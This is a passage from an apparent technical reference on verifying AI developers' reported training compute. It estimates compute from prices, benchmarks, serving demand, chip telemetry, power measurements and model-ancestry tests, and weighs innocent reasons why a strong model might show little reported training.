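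Output speed also gives a rough limit on N. To write each new token, the chips have to read the active parameters from memory, so their memory speed limits how large a model can be at a given output speed. An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes per second. If a developer spreads a copy of the model over eight of them, stores each parameter in one byte and produces 60 tokens a second for a user, the copy can read at most about 450 billion parameters per token. But an outsider can observe the output speed, not the number of chips. If the developer used sixteen chips, the limit on N would double and the corresponding R would quadruple. Developers can also have a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check together, which allows a larger model to reach the same speed.

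Price and speed are most useful for ruling out extreme estimates. A model that generates output quickly and sells at a low price is unlikely to have many trillions of active parameters. But a low price is weak evidence of low training compute, because the developer may have trained a small model for an unusually long time or may be selling at a loss.

### Reading compute from benchmark scores

Anyone with access to a model can test it, so analysts can estimate R from benchmark scores even when they know nothing about the model's design. Epoch AI collects models whose training compute it knows and, for each benchmark, fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. It then uses each curve to find the compute that corresponds to the new model's score. It checks the fit by leaving out some results and testing whether the curves still give reasonable values. When it applied this method to leading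 language models from 2024, it compared them only with models trained at least about as efficiently as Meta's Llama 3 family.

The curves give less reliable compute estimates near the top, where a large increase in compute makes little difference to the score. On an illustrative curve that rises from 50% to 88% when compute increases tenfold, scoring 52% instead of 50% raises the compute estimate by 10%, while scoring 97% instead of 95% raises it by 85%. A couple of lucky answers or some training on similar questions could add those two points.

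Using many benchmarks reduces this problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models and benchmarks on one numerical scale, so an analyst can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The method assumes no particular relationship between capability and training compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index also combines many benchmarks, but its scores are still somewhat uncertain. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

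A precise score would still leave the harder problem of allowing for algorithmic progress when converting capability into compute. If older models needed C operations to reach a score, an analyst should expect a newer one to need:

R ≈ C / g^t

where g is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency and t is the number of years between them. Scher and Thiergart use an earlier estimate of about threefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also gives threefold, which it compounds to roughly 27-fold by the end of 2026. It says that efficiency in areas such as language modelling and image classification has risen tenfold every two to five years, which is equivalent to between 1.6 and 3.2 times a year. Threefold is therefore near the top of its range.

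Ho and colleagues put the gain at about sixfold a year. The difference between three and six may sound modest, but it compounds. Suppose older models needed 6 × 10^26 FLOP to reach the new model's score, efficiency really improves sixfold a year, and the monitor assumes threefold:

| Age of the comparison models | Monitor's estimate of R | True R | Honest report as a share of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
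| 1 year | 2.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 50% |
| 2 years | 6.7 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 25% |
| 3 years | 2.2 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 13% |

With two-year-old comparison models, the monitor would expect about 47 million H100-hours of training when the developer needed only 12 million. If the developer reported the 12 million, it would appear to be hiding 35 million. That gap would be slightly too small to trigger an alarm at the 21% threshold for an error of a factor of 3, but with three-year-old comparison models, the monitor would wrongly accuse the developer.

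The opposite mistake, overestimating efficiency growth, would help a developer cheat. If efficiency rose threefold a year and the monitor assumed sixfold, its estimate after two years would be only a quarter of the true R, and a developer could hide three quarters of the training without creating a shortfall. Using recent comparison models limits both errors, because the assumed rate has less time to compound. But the monitor must know those models' compute, and leading developers seldom publish it.

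### Why capability is a weak guide to compute

Even the correct yearly rate is an average, and a single developer can improve much faster. Nesov guesses that new methods from 2026 made each operation in Anthropic's pretraining about three times as effective. A model that would have needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP before those methods would then need 10^26 with them. A monitor who assumed the same gain came steadily over a year would overestimate R for models trained just after the change.

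The trend in capability has also been uneven. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the speedup starting in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and of reinforcement learning. Someone who had extended the earlier trend would have underestimated the later models, and might have wrongly concluded that their strength came from additional pretraining.

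Some gains in capability need little or no additional training. The *International AI Safety Report* points to techniques that let models use tools and make better use of compute when they answer. A developer can raise a model's scores by giving it more time to think, which uses compute for serving or testing, not training. A small model trained on a stronger model's answers can also score far higher than expected for its own training compute.

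Pretraining loss is measured before the later stages of training, so using it would avoid some of these problems. Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have each published their company's trend in pretraining loss. Kaplan writes that researchers can use the trend to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Tools and longer thinking do not affect loss, which is an advantage for a monitor. But outsiders generally cannot measure it on a closed model, and better algorithms lower it just as more compute does. Nesov's evidence for Anthropic's new methods comes partly from the company's loss curve.

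### How high estimates produce false shortfalls

Two recent accounts from developers disagree about what a surprisingly strong model implies about its training compute. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, although he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. On this account, a monitor who infers a huge training run from a strong new Claude model will usually be wrong.

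Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) covers a model that scored above the trend on the company's internal index. The company attributed the score to more compute and organizational investment, and found no significant overall acceleration of its AI research. A monitor who inferred extra compute from the score would have been right in this case.

The accounts are compatible because Kaplan describes progress over several years, while DeepMind explains why one model rose above a trend. Steady algorithmic progress could produce most of the trend, and extra compute could lift a particular model above it. But a monitor who sees only the score cannot tell how much each contributed. Asking the developer does not fully solve this, since a developer hiding a training run would also want to credit its algorithms.

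Kaplan has said that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. Such overestimates matter most when a monitor adds up several releases. Suppose a monitor estimates that five unrelated models took 70 million GPU-hours each, or 350 million in total, when they really took a third of that, about 117 million. An honest developer reports 125 million GPU-hours that could have gone into training them, which is enough to cover the true total, but the monitor finds a shortfall of 225 million.

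It may also be more confident in that shortfall than in one for a single model. Random errors would partly cancel, making the total more accurate than the individual figures, but a bias that affects every estimate does not cancel, however many models the monitor includes. A monitor who thought that adding up five models had cut its error to a factor of 2 would raise an alarm for any report below 38% of its estimate. The honest report is 36% of the estimate, so it would trigger a false alarm.

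The mistake can carry over into forecasts for models that do not exist yet. When Nesov revised his estimates for the Opus models, he also cut his forecast for the first training stage of a larger Anthropic model from 6 × 10^27 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Had he kept the old figure, an honest report on the new model could have seemed to leave out about three quarters of the compute.

Monitors can reduce the bias by checking their methods on models whose compute they later learn. If a method gave 3 × 10^26 for a model that took 10^26, they could divide its other estimates by three. Anthropic's disclosure is only a partial guide to the correction because it gives an upper limit. The company added that many of the models used "considerably less", so the true correction could be larger. The limit also covers only "most" of the models, and Nesov thinks Anthropic's most capable ones, Mythos and Fable,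 may have used more than 10^26. A correction based on the typical Claude model could then be too large for the strongest models, which monitors would care about most. For another company, it could be too large or too small.

### Choosing and combining estimates

The errors in this table are rough judgments based on the cases above, for estimates without a consistent bias:

| Method | Open-weight models | Closed models | Rough error in R |
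|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters × tokens | N is in the files; D must come from the developer or a guess | Only if the developer discloses N and D | Under 1.5 if both are known, 2 to 4 if D is a guess |
| Chips × time × utilization | Needs chip-hours from a source other than the report under test | Same | Under 2 with full details, up to 4 without |
| Price or speed | Seldom needed, because N is already known | Often the only evidence of N | 3 to 10 |
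| Benchmark scores | Useful as a check | Available for any model outsiders can test | 3 to 10, and more with old comparison models |

For an open-weight model whose developer has published a credible token count, the monitor can estimate training compute well enough to notice when about half of the training is missing. For a closed model, the best estimate the monitor can expect from public evidence is off by about a factor of 3, and the error will often be larger.

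Combining methods helps if their errors are independent. If two estimates are each accurate to within a factor of 3, their average on a logarithmic scale would be accurate to within a factor of about 2.2. The alarm threshold would then rise from 21% of the estimate to 33%.

In practice the methods share assumptions. An analyst may use older models both to choose the number of tokens per parameter and to interpret the benchmark scores. If developers have since become more efficient, both estimates will be too high, and because they agree, the analyst will be more confident in the wrong answer. A monitor gains more from one estimate based on different evidence, such as chip-hours from a cloud provider's records, than from several based on the same older models.

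## Checking reported serving compute against customer use

A developer that trains a model inside a monitored facility has to report the chip-hours, but it could mislabel them as serving customers. The facility's total would still add up, but M, the reported compute that could have gone into the model, would exclude them. A monitor can look for this by estimating how many chips the developer needs to serve its customers and comparing that with the number declared as serving. This check doesn't need a new release, so the monitor can repeat it every month.

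### Estimating the chips a product needs

Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so the number of chips a product needs is roughly:

chips = (2 × N × T) ÷ (peak operations per second × 86,400 seconds × utilization)

where N is the number of active parameters and T is the number of tokens the model processes in a day.

A hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters that processes 10 trillion tokens a day needs 2 × 10^24 FLOP a day. An H100 at 20% utilization does about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so serving the model takes about 117,000 H100s. If the developer declares 300,000 for serving, customer use leaves about 183,000 unexplained. Those chips could do about 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days of pretraining at 40% utilization, enough to train five models at 10^26 FLOP each.

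The calculation assumes lower utilization for serving than for pretraining because chips spend much of their time waiting for parameters to load from memory when a model generates text, though much less when it processes a prompt. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes tests in which each server of eight H100s processed 52,300 prompt tokens a second or generated 22,300 output tokens a second. The DeepSeek model has 37 billion active parameters, so these speeds work out to about 49% and 21% of the chips' 16-bit peak.

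Figures from a real service also support the 20% assumption. In early 2025 DeepSeek published an overview of one day's serving, which the cloud company Atlas Cloud reposted. An average of 1,814 H800 chips handled 608 billion input tokens and wrote 168 billion output tokens. For 342 billion of the input tokens, the system reused stored results from earlier requests, which takes almost no new arithmetic. The remaining 434 billion input and output tokens took about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 21% of what the chips could do in a day at their 16-bit peak. A monitor who knew these token counts and assumed 20% would have estimated 1,880 chips, within 4% of the true number. Without knowing about the stored results, the monitor would have estimated 3,360.

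### Allowing for error

A mistake about the model's size does less damage here than in an estimate of training compute, because doubling N only doubles the estimated number of serving chips. Even so, the excess in the example would disappear if the product needed 2.6 times as many chips as the monitor thought. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Chips needed | Chips unexplained | Possible training in 90 days |
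|---|---|---|---|
| None | 117,000 | 183,000 | 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Stored results cover 44% of tokens, as at DeepSeek | 65,000 | 235,000 | 7.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Enough chips for a daily peak like DeepSeek's | 143,000 | 157,000 | 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Twice the active parameters, or half the utilization | 234,000 | 66,000 | 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Twice the parameters and half the utilization | 468,000 | None | None |

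The monitor can set an alarm threshold the same way as for a release. To keep false alarms at 1% when the estimate is accurate to within a factor of 3, it should raise an alarm only if the developer declares more than 4.7 times the estimated need, or about 550,000 chips. If the estimate is accurate to within a factor of 1.5, the threshold is about 208,000 chips. The 300,000 declared chips would trigger an alarm only with the more accurate estimate.

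An auditor with access to the facility can probably get an estimate that good. The developer can disclose the model's size, and the developer's serving logs should list the tokens for each customer. The auditor can run a sample of the logged requests on the same type of chip to measure how many tokens each chip handles per hour. Baker and colleagues say that re-running a workload should establish that it produces the claimed results and that the developer could not feasibly have produced the record without running the workload.

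Two proposals would make the developer's logs easier to check. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests hardware that issues receipts for serving and other workloads, which an operator could use to show that those workloads add up to the data center's full capacity. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would sit on every network link between a data center and the outside world and store hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the traffic. If the device also counted the responses going to customers, the auditor would have a measure of customer use independent of the developer's logs. The device would also make it harder to get the results of hidden workloads out of the data center, though it would not directly prevent those workloads.

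### Public evidence of customer use

Without that access, a monitor has to estimate the number of tokens from what companies publish. Alphabet gave an unusually direct figure in October 2026. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that traffic through Google's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, had risen 40% in three months to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. That is about 46 trillion a day.

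Even this figure leaves a wide range for the number of chips. At 20% utilization, the traffic would need about 540,000 H100-equivalents if the average token went through a model with 100 billion active parameters, and about 108,000 if the model had 20 billion. Google offers models of several sizes, so an outsider would have to guess the mix. The API figure presumably also leaves out the Gemini app, which has more than a billion monthly users.

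The number of users is a much worse guide to serving compute than the number of tokens. Ten trillion tokens a day could come from a billion people using 10,000 tokens each, or from a million programmers whose AI agents use 10 million each. A product with few customers can therefore need many chips to serve them. Web traffic has the same problem, and it also misses people who use the model through an app or another company's software.

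Revenue looks more promising, because companies usually charge by the token, but the price depends on the kind of token. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) lists DeepSeek's R1 prices as $0.14 per million input tokens when the system can reuse stored results, $0.55 when it can't, and $2.19 per million output tokens. At those prices, DeepSeek's day of traffic would have brought in $562,027. Output made up 22% of the tokens but would have earned 65% of the revenue. A monitor who knew only the revenue and the price list could narrow the total, which was actually 776 billion tokens, only to between 257 billion and 4 trillion.

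DeepSeek's actual revenue was also lower than $562,027. It charged less for its V3 model, gave discounts at night and let people use its website and app for free. A monitor who ignored free use would underestimate the number of tokens and might wrongly conclude that the company had more serving chips than it needed.

### Innocent reasons for too many serving chips

Demand varies over the day, and a company needs enough chips for the busiest hours. DeepSeek used 278 eight-chip servers at its peak but about 227 on average. At night it moved some of them from serving to research and training. If a company did this but labelled each server by its daytime use, it would report some training as serving without meaning to hide anything. A monitor can avoid the problem by asking for the hours chips spent on each kind of work instead of the number of chips assigned to it.

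The speed a company promises its customers can make a larger difference. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports that one server with Nvidia H20 chips wrote 271 tokens a second when it handled a single request as fast as possible. A setup meant to maximize total output wrote about 4,670 tokens a second per server, 17 times as many. A chip is most efficient when it works on many requests together, because it can use each parameter it fetches for all of them. A product with few customers may not get enough simultaneous requests to do this, so low demand can increase the number of chips needed per token.

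Efficiency is also poor when a model or chip is new. AMD's engineers made DeepSeek V4 run more than 100 times as fast on their chips within 26 days of its launch, according to the chip-industry analysts SemiAnalysis. This is an extreme case, because the chips barely worked for that model at first. But a monitor should still compare a developer's serving hours with the software available at the time, since a later benchmark would make an honest company look wasteful.

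Reasoning models generate tokens that customers don't see. If a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer, an outsider who counts only the answers will underestimate its output by a factor of five. That error is large enough to explain the whole excess in the example if most of the tokens are output. An auditor with the serving logs can count the reasoning tokens directly.

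Some of the chips may be serving the company's own staff. Suppose 10,000 employees each run agents that process 100 million tokens a day. That adds up to a trillion tokens a day, which would take about 12,000 chips in the example. Dean and Larsen would have the company log this use as research, so reporting it as customer serving would be an error, but not hidden training.

Reinforcement learning is harder to classify, because generating attempts uses the chips in much the same way as answering customers. At 10% utilization, the 183,000 unexplained chips could generate about 700 trillion tokens in 90 days with the 100-billion-parameter model. Only the later stage, when a model learns from those tokens, looks like training. A company could honestly describe the generating chips as running a finished model, even though their output is used to train the next one. An auditor therefore has to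 check where the output goes as well as what the chips are doing.

### When the declared serving compute is too small

The opposite mismatch, with many customers and few serving chips, can indicate that the report omits some computing. If the developer in the example declared only 40,000 chips, those chips would need to run at 58% utilization to handle 10 trillion tokens a day. That is higher than the 49% LMSYS achieved when its servers were only processing prompts. If the service could reuse stored results for 44% of the tokens, as DeepSeek's did, the required utilization would fall to 33%, which is possible for a product that processes many more input tokens than it generates.

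Another innocent explanation is that a different company is serving some of the customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other cloud partners host OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The developers may not control their partners' chips, in which case they can't switch them to research. Anthropic counts all of the revenue from these sales and pays for the compute, whereas before 2026 OpenAI counted 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the compute. Two honest developers with the same number of customers could therefore report very different amounts of revenue and serving compute.

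If the monitor can rule out these explanations, the developer is probably serving customers on chips it controls but left out of the report, or on chips at known sites that it listed under another label. In the example, the reported serving compute would be about 77,000 chips short at 20% utilization. Chips that can serve a large model can usually train one too, so the shortfall would be a reason to look for undeclared facilities.

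### Checking what the chips are doing

A monitor with access to the facility can also measure the chips' power use, temperature and memory traffic. Training and serving affect these differently, because training takes about three times as many operations as serving for the same number of tokens and regularly pauses to update the model's parameters.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier to tell training from all other work on Nvidia chips. It uses nine readings that the chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. The data came from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, with up to eight chips in a run. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It identified 98.9% of training and wrongly labelled 3.06% of other work as training.

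In the example, those error rates would make a large excess obvious. If all 300,000 chips were serving customers, the classifier would flag about 9,200 of them at any one time. If 183,000 were training, it would flag about 185,000. A hidden run on 5,000 chips would be much harder to notice, because it would add only 4,800 flags to the 9,200 false ones. The example also assumes that results from machines with at most eight chips hold for a large data center, which nobody has shown.

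The main weakness of this method is that the operator's own software reports the readings, so Rahman and Tajdari's results depend on chips that can prevent the operator from changing those readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They recorded 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work for five seconds at a time. Their classifier separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in activity when the chip updated the model's parameters.

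#### Comparing chips with a recording of declared work

Those classifiers need examples of training workloads. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that needs only examples of the work a developer has declared. The study recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200, using a small model (168 million parameters). The detector learned the current patterns that occurred while the chip processed prompts, generated tokens or sat idle, and flagged anything different.

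The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. Kimpson also inserted 188 bursts of training into ordinary serving, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. The detector found all of them, typically within 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time, and the test included less than half an hour of serving. With so little serving data, the true rate during serving could be as high as six false alarms an hour.

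Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 34,000 an hour across 300,000 chips. But the monitor would only need to check a sample to find an excess as large as the one in the example. If 183,000 of the chips were training, a random sample of 100 would include about 61 of them. The difficulty is making sure the operator can't move training off the sampled chips.

The method also depends heavily on the quality of the original recordings. Some teach the detector what declared work looks like, and others set the threshold for an alarm. When Kimpson left idle time out of both sets, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, so the mistake was easy to see. When he left it out of only the first set, the detector treated the idle time in the second set as unusual, and the threshold rose so high to allow for it that the detector missed all 188 bursts of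 training. It also raised no false alarms that might have revealed the problem.

Training during the recordings can cause the same silent failure, so a lack of alarms is not evidence that the monitor works. Kimpson recommends witnessing the recordings and then testing the detector on known training. The working detector flagged all of the ordinary training he gave it, while the failed one flagged 0.17%. This test can still miss a smaller fault, because ordinary training is easier to recognize than training mixed with other work. The recordings should also cover several days, since a reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the token-writing on other days.

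An alarm from this detector means only that the chip is doing something the developer did not declare. The alarm was on 99.8% of the time while the chip ran non-AI work. It would probably stay off if the chip were generating text for reinforcement learning with the declared model, because that looks like serving.

#### Measuring power for a whole facility

A meter on the building's power supply would be simpler to install than a probe on each chip. Kimpson and colleagues look for a rhythm in the power use. When thousands of chips train one model, they compute together and then exchange results, usually about once a second. Power use rises while they compute and falls while they exchange results. The rhythm can speed up or slow down, so their method searches for a signal whose frequency changes gradually. Serving has no regular rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

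The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each one over no more than half a second. In most of the simulations, the main training run accounted for 90% of the peak power. The detection rate stayed at 100% even when that share was as low as 20%, so the example's run on 61% of the chips would be within the tested range.

All of these results come from simulated power readings. The researchers based the training pattern on published measurements, but had to build their own model of serving and have not checked that model against a real facility. Some kinds of serving could cause false alarms, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight, which may repeat the same steps on many chips at regular intervals. Equipment that smooths a data center's power use to protect the grid could hide the training pattern.

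Measuring the total amount of energy is less informative than looking for a pattern. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computing a facility could do without using more energy than its declared work might explain:

maximum hidden operations = (uncertainty in energy for declared work + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

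The result can't exceed the number of operations the chips could perform in their free time. The uncertainty is large because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings. In the worst case, based on measurements of Nvidia A100 chips, a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the facility's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work.

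With much tighter restrictions, including a chance for the verifier to re-run the declared work, the limit fell to 5.9%. The 300,000 H100s in the example could do 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at their 16-bit peak, and 5.9% of that is about 1.4 × 10^26. If the A100 result applied to H100s, a verifier could not rule out a hidden 10^26 FLOP training run from total energy use alone, even under the tightest restrictions.

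Deliberate disguise makes physical detection less reliable, with detection rates of 43–87% in the hardest tests of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier.

Monitors could instead try to make large training runs impractical on serving chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group but very slow connections outside it. The slow connections could carry text to and from customers, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. This would be less effective against reinforcement learning, because the chips that generate attempts at tasks mostly need to send out text.

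These physical checks work only on chips that the monitor can reach. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft proposal for verification between rival states, does not cover data centers that the verifier does not know about, though it calls them a very important problem.

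## Other explanations for a strong model with little reported training

An honest developer can report little training and still release a strong model. Better algorithms may have reduced the compute the model needed, in which case the monitor's estimate of R is too high. The model may also have benefited from another company's computing, or from computing that the developer did before the reports began or recorded badly. These explanations can account for different amounts of compute, and most of them leave evidence in the model's parameters, in its outputs or in somebody's records.

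### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. The student learns from solutions the teacher has already found, so the developer can skip much of the reinforcement learning and data generation it would otherwise need. The developer normally still has to pretrain the student or start from a pretrained model.

Training on a teacher model's reasoning can save a lot of compute. The invented model with 400 billion active parameters took about 67 million H100-hours of pretraining and 90 million of reinforcement learning. If 100 billion tokens of a teacher's reasoning could replace all of that reinforcement learning, the student could learn from them in about 170,000 H100-hours. An honest developer would then report about 67 million H100-hours for a model that seemed to need 157 million.

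Real student models may gain much less. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on reasoning from three commercial models. It then scored 52–55% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 3% after training on questions and answers alone. On the harder MATH problems, it scored only 12–16%, compared with 11%. Results from such a small student are weak evidence of what a large one could learn. Still, if a model clearly outperforms every teacher its developer could have used, distillation can't be the whole explanation.

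Comparing a student model's weights with its teacher's doesn't reveal distillation, because the student learns its own weights from the teacher's text. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reports an ancestry test on small models in which true descendants scored at least 0.855 and distilled students scored about 0.002. Testers therefore look for the teacher's characteristic patterns in the student's text or predictions.

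Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, train two sets of "shadow" models, one on the teacher's reasoning and the other only on reference answers. They measure how well each shadow model predicts the teacher's reasoning, then check which set the suspect resembles. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to choose the most likely teacher from a list of candidates. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, compare recurring sentence patterns, which requires only text from each model. The method in *Watermark Basins* (2026) works only if the teacher's provider has added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words.

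| Test | Published result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Du | Detected all distilled suspects at a 2% false-alarm rate | One small teacher and one type of student |
| *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* | For all 19 students, pointed to the true teacher significantly more often than the 25% expected by chance | Accuracy fell substantially when the teacher had followed highly customized instructions |
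| Jang and colleagues | Consistently identified the source, even after later preference training and reinforcement learning | The true teacher has to be among the candidates |
| *Watermark Basins* | Detected 96–100% of distilled models at a 5% false-alarm rate | Detected 45% at a 0.1% rate in one set of tests |

A positive result for distillation doesn't clear the developer, because it could have distilled a model and also hidden some of its pretraining. The monitor should subtract from R only the work that distillation could have replaced. If the developer in the example had reported 20 million hours, distillation could explain the missing 90 million hours of reinforcement learning, but not the missing 47 million hours of pretraining.

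### Further training of an existing model

A developer that starts from a finished model inherits all of that model's pretraining, which can account for nearly all of R. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this openly with R1, a reasoning model it built on its earlier V3-Base. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports two stages of training on 512 H800 chips, lasting about 198 and 80 hours, plus about 5,000 GPU-hours to create fine-tuning data. The total is roughly 147,000 GPU-hours, compared with 2.788 million for the V3 run. A monitor whose records covered only the work on R1 would have seen about 5% of the training behind it. That share is small enough to trigger an alarm even if the monitor's estimate of R was accurate only to within a factor of 3.

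The amount of inherited training the monitor should subtract from R depends on how it estimated R. In the earlier example, a developer reported 30 million hours for a model that needed 70 million. Suppose the developer had started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million H100-hours according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). If the monitor had calculated R by counting operations, including those in the Llama run, it would subtract the Llama hours, and the gap would shrink from 40 million hours to about 9 million.

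If the monitor had inferred R from benchmark scores, the inherited training would account for much less of it. R would then be the training needed with current methods, and each hour spent training an older model produced less capability. If the Llama model was two years old and training efficiency had tripled each year, its 30.84 million hours would replace only about 3.4 million current ones. The gap would still be about 37 million hours.

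#### Comparing weights

Weights are good evidence of ancestry because training starts from random numbers. Two models that started separately should not match number for number, while a fine-tuned model usually keeps much of the original pattern. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a statistical test based on this difference. The tester generates many altered copies of one model's weights that would be as likely as the real weights if the two models were unrelated, then checks whether the real weights are more similar to the other model's than the copies are. If they are more similar than all of 999 copies, the p-value is 0.001.

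The researchers ran the test on 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 2. Twelve were fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, and nine had started independently. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values. A matching architecture is only weak evidence of ancestry, as the nine independent models show, because any developer can copy a published design. A matching tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, is weak evidence for the same reason. Both are quick to check and can suggest which older models to compare. A developer can also change the tokenizer of a model it builds on, so a mismatch doesn't rule out ancestry.

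Other weight tests are also accurate under easy conditions, ranking every related pair of models above every unrelated pair on clean benchmarks in *Training Leaves Traces*. Heavily modified models are harder to match to their originals. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) includes models that researchers made by pruning Llama-2-7b (removing parts of it) and, in some cases, training it further. One older method found almost no similarity to the original, and another gave scores below 0.58. A monitor should therefore use several tests before rejecting a developer's claim that it built on a particular model.

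Long further training could also obscure ancestry. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes a fingerprint that comes from a model's random starting weights. In one experiment, researchers trained two unrelated models on the same new text, either children's stories or computer code. Some rival methods mostly detected how similar the new text was to the old, while the fingerprint identified the true descendant both times. The researchers also tested descendants of Llama-2-7b that had trained on up to 500 billion more tokens, a quarter of the two trillion used in Llama 2's original training. These tests don't show what happens when the later training is much larger than the original.

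*Who Built This Model?* (2026) addresses the related problem of distinguishing models that share a base from models that only belong to the same series. This could help a monitor decide whether a company's successive releases reused one pretraining run.

#### Testing a closed model

Weight tests require the weights of both models. For a closed model, the developer would have to let an auditor run the comparison and, if the ancestor was never released, supply a saved copy of it.

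A monitor without access to a model's weights can compare its outputs with those of a possible ancestor. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that sends both models the same prompts and counts how often they produce the same token. It compares this rate with the rates for control models of similar ability and independent origin. Suppose the model agrees with its possible ancestor on 45% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 38%. If the true rates were equal, a lead that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests. The choice of controls matters because models trained on similar data may agree without sharing any weights.

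*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers a more exact test when the ancestor's owner cooperates. The tester needs to know the order of the ancestor's training data, because the test relies on the fact that models memorize text seen late in training better than text seen earlier. The owner could reveal just part of that order, such as the sequence of Wikipedia articles.

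None of these tests measures how much training a developer added to the ancestor model. A developer could download an open-weight model and train it for another 60 million hours at a hidden site, and the result could still pass every ancestry test.

### Training completed before reporting began

The developer may have trained the model before it had to report anything, which could explain the entire shortfall. This explanation is most plausible for the first releases under a new monitoring scheme and becomes less plausible each year.

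The model's knowledge cutoff, the date of the latest events covered by its training data, can help show whether it was trained before reporting began. Suppose reporting began in January 2026 and the developer releases a model in September. If the model can accurately describe events from March 2026 with its search tools switched off, at least some of its training took place after reporting began. But that training could have been a small update to an older model. Accurate answers about many minor events from the months after reporting began would be better evidence of substantial pretraining than accurate answers about a few headlines.

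An early cutoff is weaker evidence, because developers may train on old data. The two gpt-oss models had a cutoff fourteen months before their release, so a model with a cutoff in late 2025 could have been trained before or after January 2026.

The monitor can also check whether the developer had enough chips at the time. Completing 70 million H100-hours in the six months before reporting began would have taken about 16,000 H100s. If purchase and rental records show only 5,000, the developer needs another explanation. A monitor could avoid much of this problem by requiring each developer to declare its existing models and deposit digital fingerprints of their weights when reporting begins.

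### A bought or licensed model

A company can also release a model that another company trained. This can account for all of R except any training the buyer added. The sale should leave a contract, payments and a file transfer, and the released weights should match the seller's copy almost exactly. If the monitor lacks access to both copies, it can compare the models' answers.

If the seller also reports to the monitor, the missing hours should appear in the seller's report, and the monitor can count them once and subtract them from the buyer's requirement. If the seller doesn't report, the licence may show that the buyer hid nothing, but the training still took place on chips the monitor couldn't see. This arrangement would comply with a rule that limited each developer's own training, but not with a treaty that limited all training. The same distinction applies when a developer builds on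 an open-weight model from an unmonitored company.

### Gaps and mistakes in the report

An honest reporting mistake can create as large a shortfall as a hidden training run. In this reference's opening example, a developer reported 10 million chip-hours for a model that needed about 69 million. If the developer had counted hours per eight-chip server instead of per chip, the true figure would be 80 million chip-hours and there would be no shortfall.

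Smaller gaps can come from leaving out a rented cluster or a stage of training. DeepSeek used 119,000 of V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours to teach the model to handle longer texts. Omitting this stage would have made the reported total 4% too low, a gap far too small to detect with most estimates of R.

A correction should agree with records made before the monitor asked about the discrepancy, such as cloud invoices, job logs and electricity bills. It should also apply to every figure the mistake affected. If a developer counted eight-chip servers as single chips, its figures for serving and experiments on the same machines should rise eightfold too, and the new total should fit the facility's power use. A correction that changes only the entry under suspicion deserves less trust. Repeated mistakes that understate training are also suspicious, because careless reporting should sometimes overstate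 it.

### Checking DeepSeek's reported training run

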